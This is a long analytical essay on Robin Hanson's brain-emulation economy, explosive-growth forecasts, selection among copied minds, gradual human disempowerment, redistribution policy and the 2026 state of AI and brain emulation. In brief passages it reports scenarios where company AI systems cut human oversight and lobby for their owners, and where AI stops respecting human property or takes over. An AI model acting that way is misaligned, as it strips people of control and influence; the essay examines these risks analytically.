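Growth could also accelerate because digital minds do research. Suppose software does all the research on better software, and the first doubling of its quality takes a year. The same computers then provide twice the research effort. But further progress gets harder because researchers use up the easy ideas.

If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The calculation then allows an unlimited number of doublings within four years, though something outside it would stop them first. If each takes three times as much effort as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a factor of 2. A scenario with specific dates, such as *AI 2027*, needs the factor to be below 2 for at least a while.

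Hanson tried a version of this in his formal model by letting technology improve with experience of production. He chose values that reproduced today's growth, and found that shifting a little work from humans to machines then greatly sped up growth. When the exponent on human labour fell from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth could not settle at a steady rate and kept accelerating. Without the feedback from production to technology, the drop to 0.241 shortened the doubling time only to 14 years.

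These numbers are hard to take literally, since automation has already moved more than 1 per cent of human work to machines without any such result. They do show that a model with feedback can be very close to the threshold between ordinary and explosive growth, where an error too small to notice in the data would reverse the forecast. Ruan, citing 2026 work by Davidson, calls the conditions under which automated AI research leads to explosive growth "demanding".

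For the whole economy to grow quickly, better software also has to affect the rest of it. *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Software could therefore improve very quickly for a time while output of steel, food and housing grew much as before.

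### Why estimates differ so widely

Some economists expect AI to add less to output in a decade than Hanson's em economy would add in a day. The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who calculated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could affect (about 20 per cent), the share of those that firms would find worthwhile to automate within the decade (about 23 per cent), and the cost saving on each automated task (about 14 per cent).

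If firms automated every task that AI could affect, with the same savings, the gain would be about 3 per cent. If AI could do all tasks, the gain would be only 14 per cent over ten years. Hanson's growth rates require machines to become far cheaper than people, and owners to reinvest the proceeds in more machines that can also do everything. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out this reinvestment, which is reasonable for a forecast about tools that help with a twentieth of the work.

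| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI does about 5% of tasks, each 14% cheaper | Productivity up 0.66% in ten years |
| Two-task example | Half of all tasks become free over ten years | About 7% extra growth a year, then no more |
| Hanson, formal model with some human jobs | Human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 | Doubling every 27 months |
| Hanson, formal model | Machines can do all jobs | Doubling every 18 months |
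| Forethought, on Binder's work | Free labour, current production methods | Doubling about once a year |
| Hanson, growth modes | The next speed-up resembles past ones | Doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra output in a decade to explosive growth. They attribute the gap mainly to who made the forecasts. AI researchers tend to expect AI that can do everything people do, and most economists do not. The people who made the low forecasts also considered only recent models, such as GPT-4, and assumed that slow adoption and limited demand would hold AI back.

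Much of the disagreement is thus about which technology to assume, and a scenario analyst can set that part aside. A scenario with cheap ems already assumes that machines can do all mental work, so Acemoglu's estimate doesn't apply to it, though the estimate could still be right about the 2020s. People who share that assumption still disagree about how easily plentiful goods can replace scarce ones, how quickly people can build physical capital, and whether research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows. Reasonable answers to these questions imply anything from a boom that ends after a decade or two to an economy that doubles every year.

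A doubling time of weeks is much harder to defend. Physical equipment would have to reproduce itself more than ten times faster than Binder's estimate allows, with no laws or habits slowing it down.

### What measured growth shows so far

The world economy has not begun to accelerate. Its output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, when it reached $74 trillion, according to Open Philanthropy. The fastest doubling listed in *Hyperbolic growth* took 15 years and ended in 1975. Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with no single technology causing a visible short-term acceleration.

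Productivity may have been growing by a roughly constant amount each year (additively) rather than by a roughly constant percentage (exponentially). *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared these two descriptions of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Under the additive description, productivity that rises from 100 to 102 in one year takes 50 years to reach 200 and another 100 years to reach 400. This description fitted better across countries and periods, and it gave useful long-term forecasts, while the exponential one did not. The result counts against growth models that assume a constant percentage of technical progress, including Hanson's. It is less relevant to an economy where most growth comes from building more workers, since that does not require productivity to rise.

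In the paper with the formal model, Hanson cited his projection from historical trends that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. World output grew by only about 3 per cent that year. He gave the date as a median with large uncertainty, so a delay of a few decades would not refute the projection.

Robot production is growing unevenly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which are far more useful in factories today, but their output doubles only every eight years. Epoch AI warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny and unusual base.

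However, a fast-growing new sector could have little noticeable effect on total growth for years. If it made up a thousandth of the economy and doubled every year, it would add a tenth of a percentage point to growth in its first year, and would take about ten years to become as large as the rest of the economy was at the start. Hanson illustrates a much more abrupt transition, with a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks. The growth rate is less than half a per cent above its old value in one year and 6 per cent above it in the next, so growth of 4 per cent would become 4.24 per cent. Few economists would notice that change in the annual figures, but within six years of it the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

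## What competition selects for, and who keeps influence

When an economy can double its workforce in a month by copying people, the mix of workers can change quickly too. If some people's copies multiply faster than others', their temperament becomes the most common, whether or not anybody wanted that. In his 1994 article, Hanson argued that copying would make the Darwinian evolution of values "a powerful force in human history" again, after a few centuries in which society changed too fast for it to have much effect.

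### How copying speeds up selection

Selection happens when individuals differ, pass on their traits, and leave unequal numbers of successors. It can shape a society only if it works faster than other kinds of change, because a trait that helps today may be useless by the time it becomes common.

Selection on human values is usually too slow for this. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. If all their descendants also had nine children per family while other couples had two, a group that began as one person in a million would make up half the population in about 230 years, roughly the time since the Industrial Revolution began. In practice, values pass unreliably from parent to child, some children leave the group, and Hutterite families have since become much smaller.

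An em's copy starts with all of the original's values and skills, so the number of copies can grow as fast as factories can build hardware and lenders will pay for it. Suppose a lineage, meaning one scanned person and all her copies, begins as one worker in 1,000. The time it takes to become half the workforce depends on how much faster it grows than the rest in each round of copying:

| Extra growth per round | Rounds needed | Time at 25 years a round | Time at one month a round |
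|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 17,000 years | 58 years |
| 10% | 73 | 1,800 years | 6 years |
| 100% | 10 | 250 years | 10 months |

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two. That is long enough for monthly rounds of selection to act on large differences between people, but not on small ones. Some differences would be very large, since one person might refuse to be copied at all while another might agree to a million copies.

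Selection also needs new variation, and exact copies provide none. Once the most willing and able lineages dominate, further change can come only from copies growing apart through age and experience, or from somebody altering them. Hanson accepted this limit, and thought the dominant values would soon be those of the few early uploads with the most extreme values, and would then change only as fast as people's values can drift or adapt. So at first, selection would mostly be among personalities that already exist.

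Investors could speed up this selection by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay a loan. They could also try drugs or even torture on a copy, then restart it from the same point and try something else. Hanson did not advocate such experiments, but he expected that someone would run them if they worked. He suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. Caplan's prediction that owners would pick docile copies also relies on selection, but by owners rather than by lenders and the copies themselves.

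### Which values would spread

Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term financial return, counting spending on copies, skills and leisure as investments, rather than whatever produces the most copies. Lineages reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of wealth. Those that copy themselves just because they like company would grow quickly and then fall behind. Leisure would survive to the extent that it keeps workers productive, and other comforts would tend to disappear.

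Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a new copy could try a venture that would pay very well but would probably fail, leaving the copy with no money and no hardware. Many people would refuse. Others would regard the loss as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the lineage would lose only what that copy had experienced since it was made. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread, because people who hold it can take profitable risks that others turn down.

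Selection favours people who care little about losing one copy of themselves but a great deal about losing all of them, so recklessness is not a winning trait. Suppose a bet has a 60 per cent chance of tripling the stake and otherwise loses it. If a million copies each bet separately, their lineage can stake everything and be almost sure of gaining about 80 per cent. If the lineage's whole fortune instead rides on a single bet each round, staking everything ten times in a row leaves it a 0.6 per cent chance of having anything left. By staking half each time, it would typically grow by 15 per cent a round.

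Hanson thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to change. Early brain emulations probably could not have children, because nobody would know how to model a developing brain. Even once they could, a child would be a poor investment. Like children, adults bring new perspectives, but they can be copied at once and cost far less.

### Why a few lineages might earn most wages

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that most wages will go to a few hundred to a thousand clans, his term for lineages of copies of the same person. The best human contract lawyer can serve only so many clients, so the rest hire someone else. An emulated lawyer can be copied to meet the demand, so the second-best may get no work. The people copied to start a thousand clans would be about one in eight million of those now alive.

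The first lineages would also have more experience than later ones, and employers would know what they could do. Hanson concluded that delaying uploading would increase inequality, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and the first uploads could multiply and run fast at once, before anyone else could compete. His conclusion depends on scanning staying expensive or volunteers staying few. If the delay also made scanning cheap, thousands of people could start together.

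Some work might remain open to more lineages. Hanson noted that copies of one person think alike, which could hurt them in creative trades. He also thought copies would try hard to differ from each other, as identical twins raised together seem to. Employers might also avoid relying on a single lineage because its members would share blind spots. The figure of a few hundred or a thousand is therefore a guess, though wages seem unlikely to stay spread over billions of people once the best workers can be copied.

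### Traits that competition may remove

People value many things that may not help anyone earn a living. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways people could lose them. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, much as a firm hires outside accountants, until nothing conscious remains. The economy could still be complex and productive, but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

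In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and dancing. He suggests that humans evolved some of these partly as displays. A good joke or a difficult dance is hard to fake, so it shows that the performer is clever or healthy. Uploads might prove their abilities with less effort, for instance by letting an employer inspect their records. Those who still spent time on such pleasures would gradually be outcompeted by those who devoted everything to growth. Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy is a global policy that changes which traits are advantageous, and that this would need a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level.

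Consciousness would probably not be lost until after the em era, because losing it requires people to take minds apart and rebuild them, which nobody can yet do in Hanson's scenario. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era would end when people could merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that what came next was especially hard to predict. Play could start to disappear sooner, because people already differ in how much they care about it. But if the most productive people alive today are a good guide to ems, as Hanson thinks, some humour and friendship would survive because they help people work together.

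### Futures that almost nobody would choose

Bostrom's scenarios are examples of what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but it must differ greatly and persistently from what the world's most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand, so a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count.

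The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. No one could choose this outcome for humanity, and most people would probably have rejected it.

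Much of modern life seems to contradict this picture. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and they have not lost out to rivals as a result. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can make inefficient choices without threatening their survival. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to weed out unsuitable institutions before conditions change again.

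The em economy would double in a month, but that month would feel like about 83 years to a typical em. Em firms and customs would therefore have most of a lifetime to compete under roughly similar conditions.

Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition is bound to decide the outcome without any of them, then

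P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of these)

If each factor is one half, the result is at least 12.5 per cent. Bringing it below 1 per cent with three equal factors requires giving each condition at least a 78 per cent chance of appearing when the earlier ones have not. Assadi wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and recommends no particular numbers. The formula is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the competition. But the true probability could be lower if competition might fade for some other reason. The result also has to be reduced by the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

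Each condition is possible but hard to count on. A world government has never existed. One country might conquer the rest if its growth accelerated first. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi notes that a similar speed-up could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95 per cent. But a single world state could become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Caplan has pointed out that it could also stagnate without falling behind anyone.

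Independent actors do sometimes coordinate. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Digital minds might do better, for example by building machines that enforce a treaty automatically, but each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the code. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared to work correctly but contained a hidden way to cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead.

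A strong defence would let a community ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. Great distances in space might one day protect people in the same way, but far too late to affect a transition on Earth.

AI could also help people choose their future. Assadi suggests AI systems that keep their goals, never age and enforce the law could preserve a society's values indefinitely. This would count as humanity's choice even if only a small group had picked the goals, so it would be little comfort to everyone else. He also doubts that deliberate efforts to stop competition would achieve much. If competition matters because leaders have little control over history, they will have little control over competition too.

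### Living on capital

Humans can lose their jobs to machines and still do well if they own the machines. Hanson argued in 1994 that after an upload transition most people could stop working and yet "get richer and richer". They would need a mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. Part of every copy's wages would then go to them as loan repayments.

Humans could grow richer and less important at the same time. Suppose they own 90 per cent of all capital when copying begins, and em lineages own the rest. Capital earns 53 per cent a year, the highest return in the small model used earlier for wages. Humans save 50 per cent of their income and ems save 90 per cent. After about ten years, humans would own 50 per cent of the capital and be about 16 times richer than at the start. After about twenty years, they would own 10 per cent of the capital and be about 240 times richer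 than at the start. Hanson advised people who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

The ems would do nearly all the work, which raises the question of why they would keep paying humans. Hanson answered that many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but such revolts are rare. Our children could refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, and short people could kill all the tall people. Revolts are rare partly because anyone who joins one has to wonder which group will be next, and partly because people have friends and business partners in other groups. In *The Age of Em*, ems may also retire, so a rule that let workers take the savings of idle humans would put the ems' own savings at risk.

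Hanson was less confident about groups that live apart. Neighbouring nations go to war, and slaves and segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and courts. He thought it might be especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. He also admitted that people might fail to diversify their investments and then demand that politicians repair the damage. He acknowledged that political systems have often missed deals that would benefit everyone.

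Hanson's later scenario makes integration difficult. If a human takes one minute to answer a question, an em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of almost 17 hours. Ems and humans would share banks and courts, but they would have few close friendships and hardly any social life together. Even so, human property rights might have to last only a year or two of calendar time before the em era ended. To the ems who had to respect those rights, though, that would seem longer than almost any human legal system has lasted.

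### Why institutions serve people

Property rights exist only while courts, police and governments enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such institutions look after people. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions look after people in large part because of this dependence, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. If machines gradually replaced people, the dependence would weaken and people could permanently lose their influence, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

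The argument starts with the economy. For over a century, about 60 per cent of output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Firms supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn their money by working. If machines did the work, that income would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

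Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that has humans check every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Firms must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they employ people, but few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. If students think there will be no work for translators, fewer will study languages, and publishers will then have to buy translation software sooner.

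Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might keep getting richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, much as in the calculation above. Or they might struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either outcome could go unnoticed for some time if growth figures were high.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say. Oil states are an imperfect test of this. Several governments that depend on oil revenue have kept their citizens content or quiet without giving them much power, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive even when a government loses some of the dependence on its citizens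 that helped create them. But Norway still relies on human officials, soldiers and workers, so it does not show what would happen if the state needed none of them.

Culture has always depended on people to make and pass on songs, news and beliefs, so an idea that ruins everyone who adopts it eventually runs short of people to spread it. Machines that write, perform and keep people company could go on spreading ideas that hold attention or suit the machines' owners, even if those ideas harm the people who adopt them.

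Kulveit and colleagues think that when people lose influence over the economy, the state or public opinion, they find it harder to keep influence over the others. Voters may therefore be less able to use the state to protect their jobs, and public opinion may be less able to keep governments in check. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping opinion, and friendlier laws then bring them more profit. A government that relies less on its citizens can use AI to influence what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

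Hanson's comparison with retirees has a real weakness. Workers rarely rob retired people, even though retirees do little paid work, but retirees also vote and have working children, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves. If no human's work were needed, nobody would have children whose work the state depended on. It is hard to measure how much this matters, because every society on record has needed most of its adults to work.

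### Would people let it happen?

Some critics doubt that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out feedback that might stop it. He argues that people are treated as onlookers both in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses.

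People have often fought machines that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In recent years, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, among other things. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and people who have lost their work or independence to it. He also expects regions to take different paths, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly.

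Jedlička's main proposal is the "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly before that AI exists. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which the decline is smooth and the same everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that people would keep their influence. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička himself describes the direct effects of such revolts as often short-lived. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so people have most power to resist before machines have replaced them, when the harm is still hard to see. Regional differences would also help less if the regions that moved fastest grew much richer than the others. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, though they say little about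 open conflict.

Jedlička makes no forecast of his own. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His paper gives good reason to expect a more violent and uneven transition, but it does not establish who would win.

### Sharing the returns from capital

Human ownership protects most people only if most people own something. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. These figures come from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026), a survey of policies for spreading the gains from AI. The paper defines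 transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can.

In their model, output needs both physical capital, such as computers and robots, and mental work, which humans or AI can supply. If some essential mental tasks still need people, human labour keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of them, its software can spread to every available machine, so mental work becomes plentiful and the supply of hardware limits output. In the long run, the share of income going to owners of physical capital approaches 100 per cent.

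The two-task formula used earlier for growth shows why. If the two inputs are hardware and software, in equal amounts, each earns half of all income. If software then becomes ten times as plentiful while hardware stays the same, hardware's share rises to 91 per cent, and if software becomes 100 times as plentiful, it rises to 99 per cent.

A tax on the use of AI software, known as a token tax, would therefore bring in less and less. A tax that took half of all software income would at first raise 25 per cent of output, then 4.5 per cent, then 0.5 per cent. Growiec and colleagues compare it with several other policies:

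| Policy | Effect on income inequality once AI can do all the work |
|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (everyone owns a stake in the machines) | Lower, because ownership itself is more equal |
| Tax on capital, paid out equally as a basic income | Lower, though ownership stays concentrated |
| Permits to build robots and computers, with the revenue shared | Lower, and harder to evade than a tax on existing machines |
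| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out equally | Somewhat lower |
| Token tax, paid out equally | Little lasting effect |

If one person earns 10 from capital and another earns 190, a 50 per cent tax on capital income collects 100. Sharing that equally leaves them with 55 and 145. The payment has to keep pace with capital income, because a fixed sum soon becomes trivial in a growing economy, and capital owners would have a strong incentive to lobby against raising it.

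Universal basic capital grows with the capital stock without any such adjustment. But people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. Either policy works better if countries cooperate, since owners can move capital abroad. A country that imports its AI might also be unable to tax much of the income from it, because that income would belong to foreigners.

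These results show which policies would work if a government adopted and could enforce them. Growiec and colleagues assume throughout their policy analysis that AI does not take over. They also describe a case in which AI systems come to control their own earnings but still respect human property. Humans and AI then both accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy gradually vanishes. If the two economies compete for energy, land or minerals, AI might stop respecting human property, which would make any redistribution policy irrelevant.

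Redistribution also depends on politics. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments listen to people partly because they need them, the best time to set up a capital fund is while that need lasts. A law that gives everyone a stake in the fund would create millions of owners with a reason to defend it, though a later government could still repeal the law.

### Votes and obedient AI

Humans might keep control by outvoting ems (emulated human minds), but no obvious voting rule makes that control last and also gives ems a reason to accept it. Hanson warned in 1994 that one man, one vote might need substantial changes once people could copy themselves. If every em had a vote, a lineage of 10 billion copies of one person could outvote all of humanity. If no em had a vote, a voting minority would govern the workers who ran the economy, which is close to the kind of segregation that Hanson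 thought led to revolt. If each lineage had one vote, a thousand lineages would have almost no say among billions of human voters.

AI software might never seek the right to vote. Human voters would then keep their formal power, but to use it they would need reliable information and officials who carried out their decisions. If AI systems wrote the news, drafted the laws and commanded the police, an election could change the government without changing much else. Voting would still be worth having because it lets people remove a bad government without violence, but its value would depend on whether the AI systems obeyed the winner.

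AI that faithfully serves its users would remove one danger, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough. Suppose every company has an AI system that does exactly what the owners want. The owners want profit, so the systems replace workers, cut human oversight wherever it slows them down, and lobby for laws that favor their owners. Each owner might prefer that all firms keep more people in charge, but an owner who did so alone would lose customers to the others.

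Faithful AI could also make coordination easier. Assadi suggests that leaders might use AI assistants to negotiate better and stay calm in a crisis. A union could use one to compare employers' offers, and a voter to check a politician's claims. But a company with a million times as much computing power as they have could run far more assistants, or better ones, and use them to argue the other side. With obedient AI, ordinary people's influence would therefore depend largely on how much of the hardware they own or control.

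## If software AI arrives before brain emulation

The people who own that hardware might never run an em on it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that ems arrive while the rest of AI is less than halfway to human ability, which leaves a long period in which employers want em workers. If software AI could already do the work, employers would have little reason to pay for copies of people.

Hanson inferred the gap from the pace of AI research. He often asked experienced researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, AI would cover 25 to 50 per cent of the distance in a century, and he expected cheap ems within about that time.

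This survey was informal, and its unit is vague. Two researchers could agree on every fact about their field and still disagree about whether it had come 5 or 30 per cent of the way.

### AI capability in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a more definite measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length.

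Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

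Converting these figures into a fraction of the way to human ability requires a definition of human ability and a unit of progress. Suppose human ability means finishing a project that takes a skilled person a month, or about 170 working hours. Sixteen hours is then 9 per cent of the way if progress is measured in hours, and 70 per cent if it is measured in doublings from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. Whether AI is "less than halfway" today therefore depends on the unit. Hanson's premise is about the day ems arrive, so whether it holds also depends on how far off ems are.

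### The state of brain emulation

The cost of mapping brains has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm wiring diagram to about $100 per neuron for recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map took a decade and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Januszewski and Jain wrote in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

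A map of a brain's wiring doesn't show how its neurons behave. Nobody has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time. The closest attempts have recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in a roundworm.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) gives an idea of how much the wiring alone can do. The team turned the wiring map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires at a threshold. They took every setting from an earlier published model and trained nothing. They put the network in a simulated body, with fixed rules that turned smells into sensory signals and the firing of leg neurons into steps.

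The simulated flies reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the original flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 per cent. Success therefore depended on both the real wiring and feedback from the senses.

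The same network failed many finer tests. Minnick and colleagues checked 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using criteria set in advance, and seven passed. One failure involved the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. In a living fly, this neuron sends its signal partly through an electrical connection that the map doesn't record, and the model's signal got through only after the researchers added that connection by hand. The model's responses to different smells also overlapped far too much. Each odour activated 68 per cent of the cells in a region used for smell memory, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To bring this into a realistic range, the researchers had to cut one class of connection to 15 per cent of the strength the map implied.

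A more famous virtual fly had appeared in March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems released a video of one walking to food, grooming and eating. Its chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the body model already contained the walking and grooming, so even random signals could have produced fly-like behaviour. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes much of this, saying that the walking controllers were trained to imitate real flies and that the activity in the fly's visual system was somewhat "decorative". The objection is weaker against the October experiment, because a shuffled brain in the same body mostly failed.

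Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reported that researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The run showed that computers can simulate that many neurons, but the model was not a copy of any person's mind.

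*State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Max Schons, who worked on that report, guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He would not be surprised if the human one took 20 to 50 years longer. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes these dates and adds that they probably refer to a generic brain whose connections never change. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn.

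Hanson's argument requires ems that can learn, because it assumes that somebody trains an em for a job and then copies it. Learning may also be the hardest part to emulate. Scientists can view a synapse in full detail only by destroying the tissue, so they cannot watch the same synapse change over days in that detail.

### Could ems still come first?

If human emulation is 20 years away or more, Hanson's premise requires software AI to stall for most of that time. It might, if current methods stop improving. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would also give emulation time to catch up, and the memo treats this as one of the few cases in which paying for emulation now would be worthwhile. But such a ban would be a large coordinated effort, which the do-little baseline excludes. Anyone who defends the premise this way also has to explain why governments that could stop AI everywhere would let firms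 copy people freely.

Software AI could also speed up brain emulation. If AI that matched people at all mental work arrived tomorrow, it could trace neurons and design experiments, but neurons would still take months to grow in the laboratory, and somebody would have to slice and scan a brain. According to the memo, a human emulation would take at least six months even then, and more likely over a year. Ems would then enter a labour market that already had cheap digital workers.

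Brain emulations would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the state of every connection has to fit in memory. That hardware would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run the emulation at up to five times human speed. All the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations at once. These figures are rough, and they are based on an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* that the AI model Claude mostly wrote.

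To compete with a person who earns $50 an hour, such an em would have to become 80 to 1,600 times cheaper, depending on the number of chips and whether it reached the higher speed. If computing prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in his growth model, this would take 13 to 21 years. That is before or around the time Schons expects a human emulation, so by then running costs may not keep employers from using ems. However, software AI would use the same cheaper chips, so employers would still choose it if it could do the same jobs with far less computing.

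### AI as ordinary software

Hanson had planned for this possibility in a 2015 proposal to study AI as an accumulation of ordinary software. Open Philanthropy later funded the proposal. George Mason University budgeted $264,525 over three years for a quarter of Hanson's time during term and half his time in the summer, plus an assistant, travel and a computer.

In the first year he would collect models of what software costs to write, test, extend and adapt to new settings. In these models, a program's cost and value depend on how wide a range of tasks it covers, how many similar programs came before it, and how much its surroundings vary. In the second year he would describe AI near human level in the same terms, with special attention to AI that writes software. In the third year he would give talks, write articles and perhaps another book, and make a comparison with the em scenario.

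Suppose, using invented numbers, that adapting an AI system to a new firm costs $200,000, and that the system saves $20,000 a year for each worker who uses it. A firm with 20 such workers recovers the cost in six months, while a firm with two needs five years. A forecaster can then predict that large firms will adopt the system first and that small ones will wait until adaptation gets cheaper.

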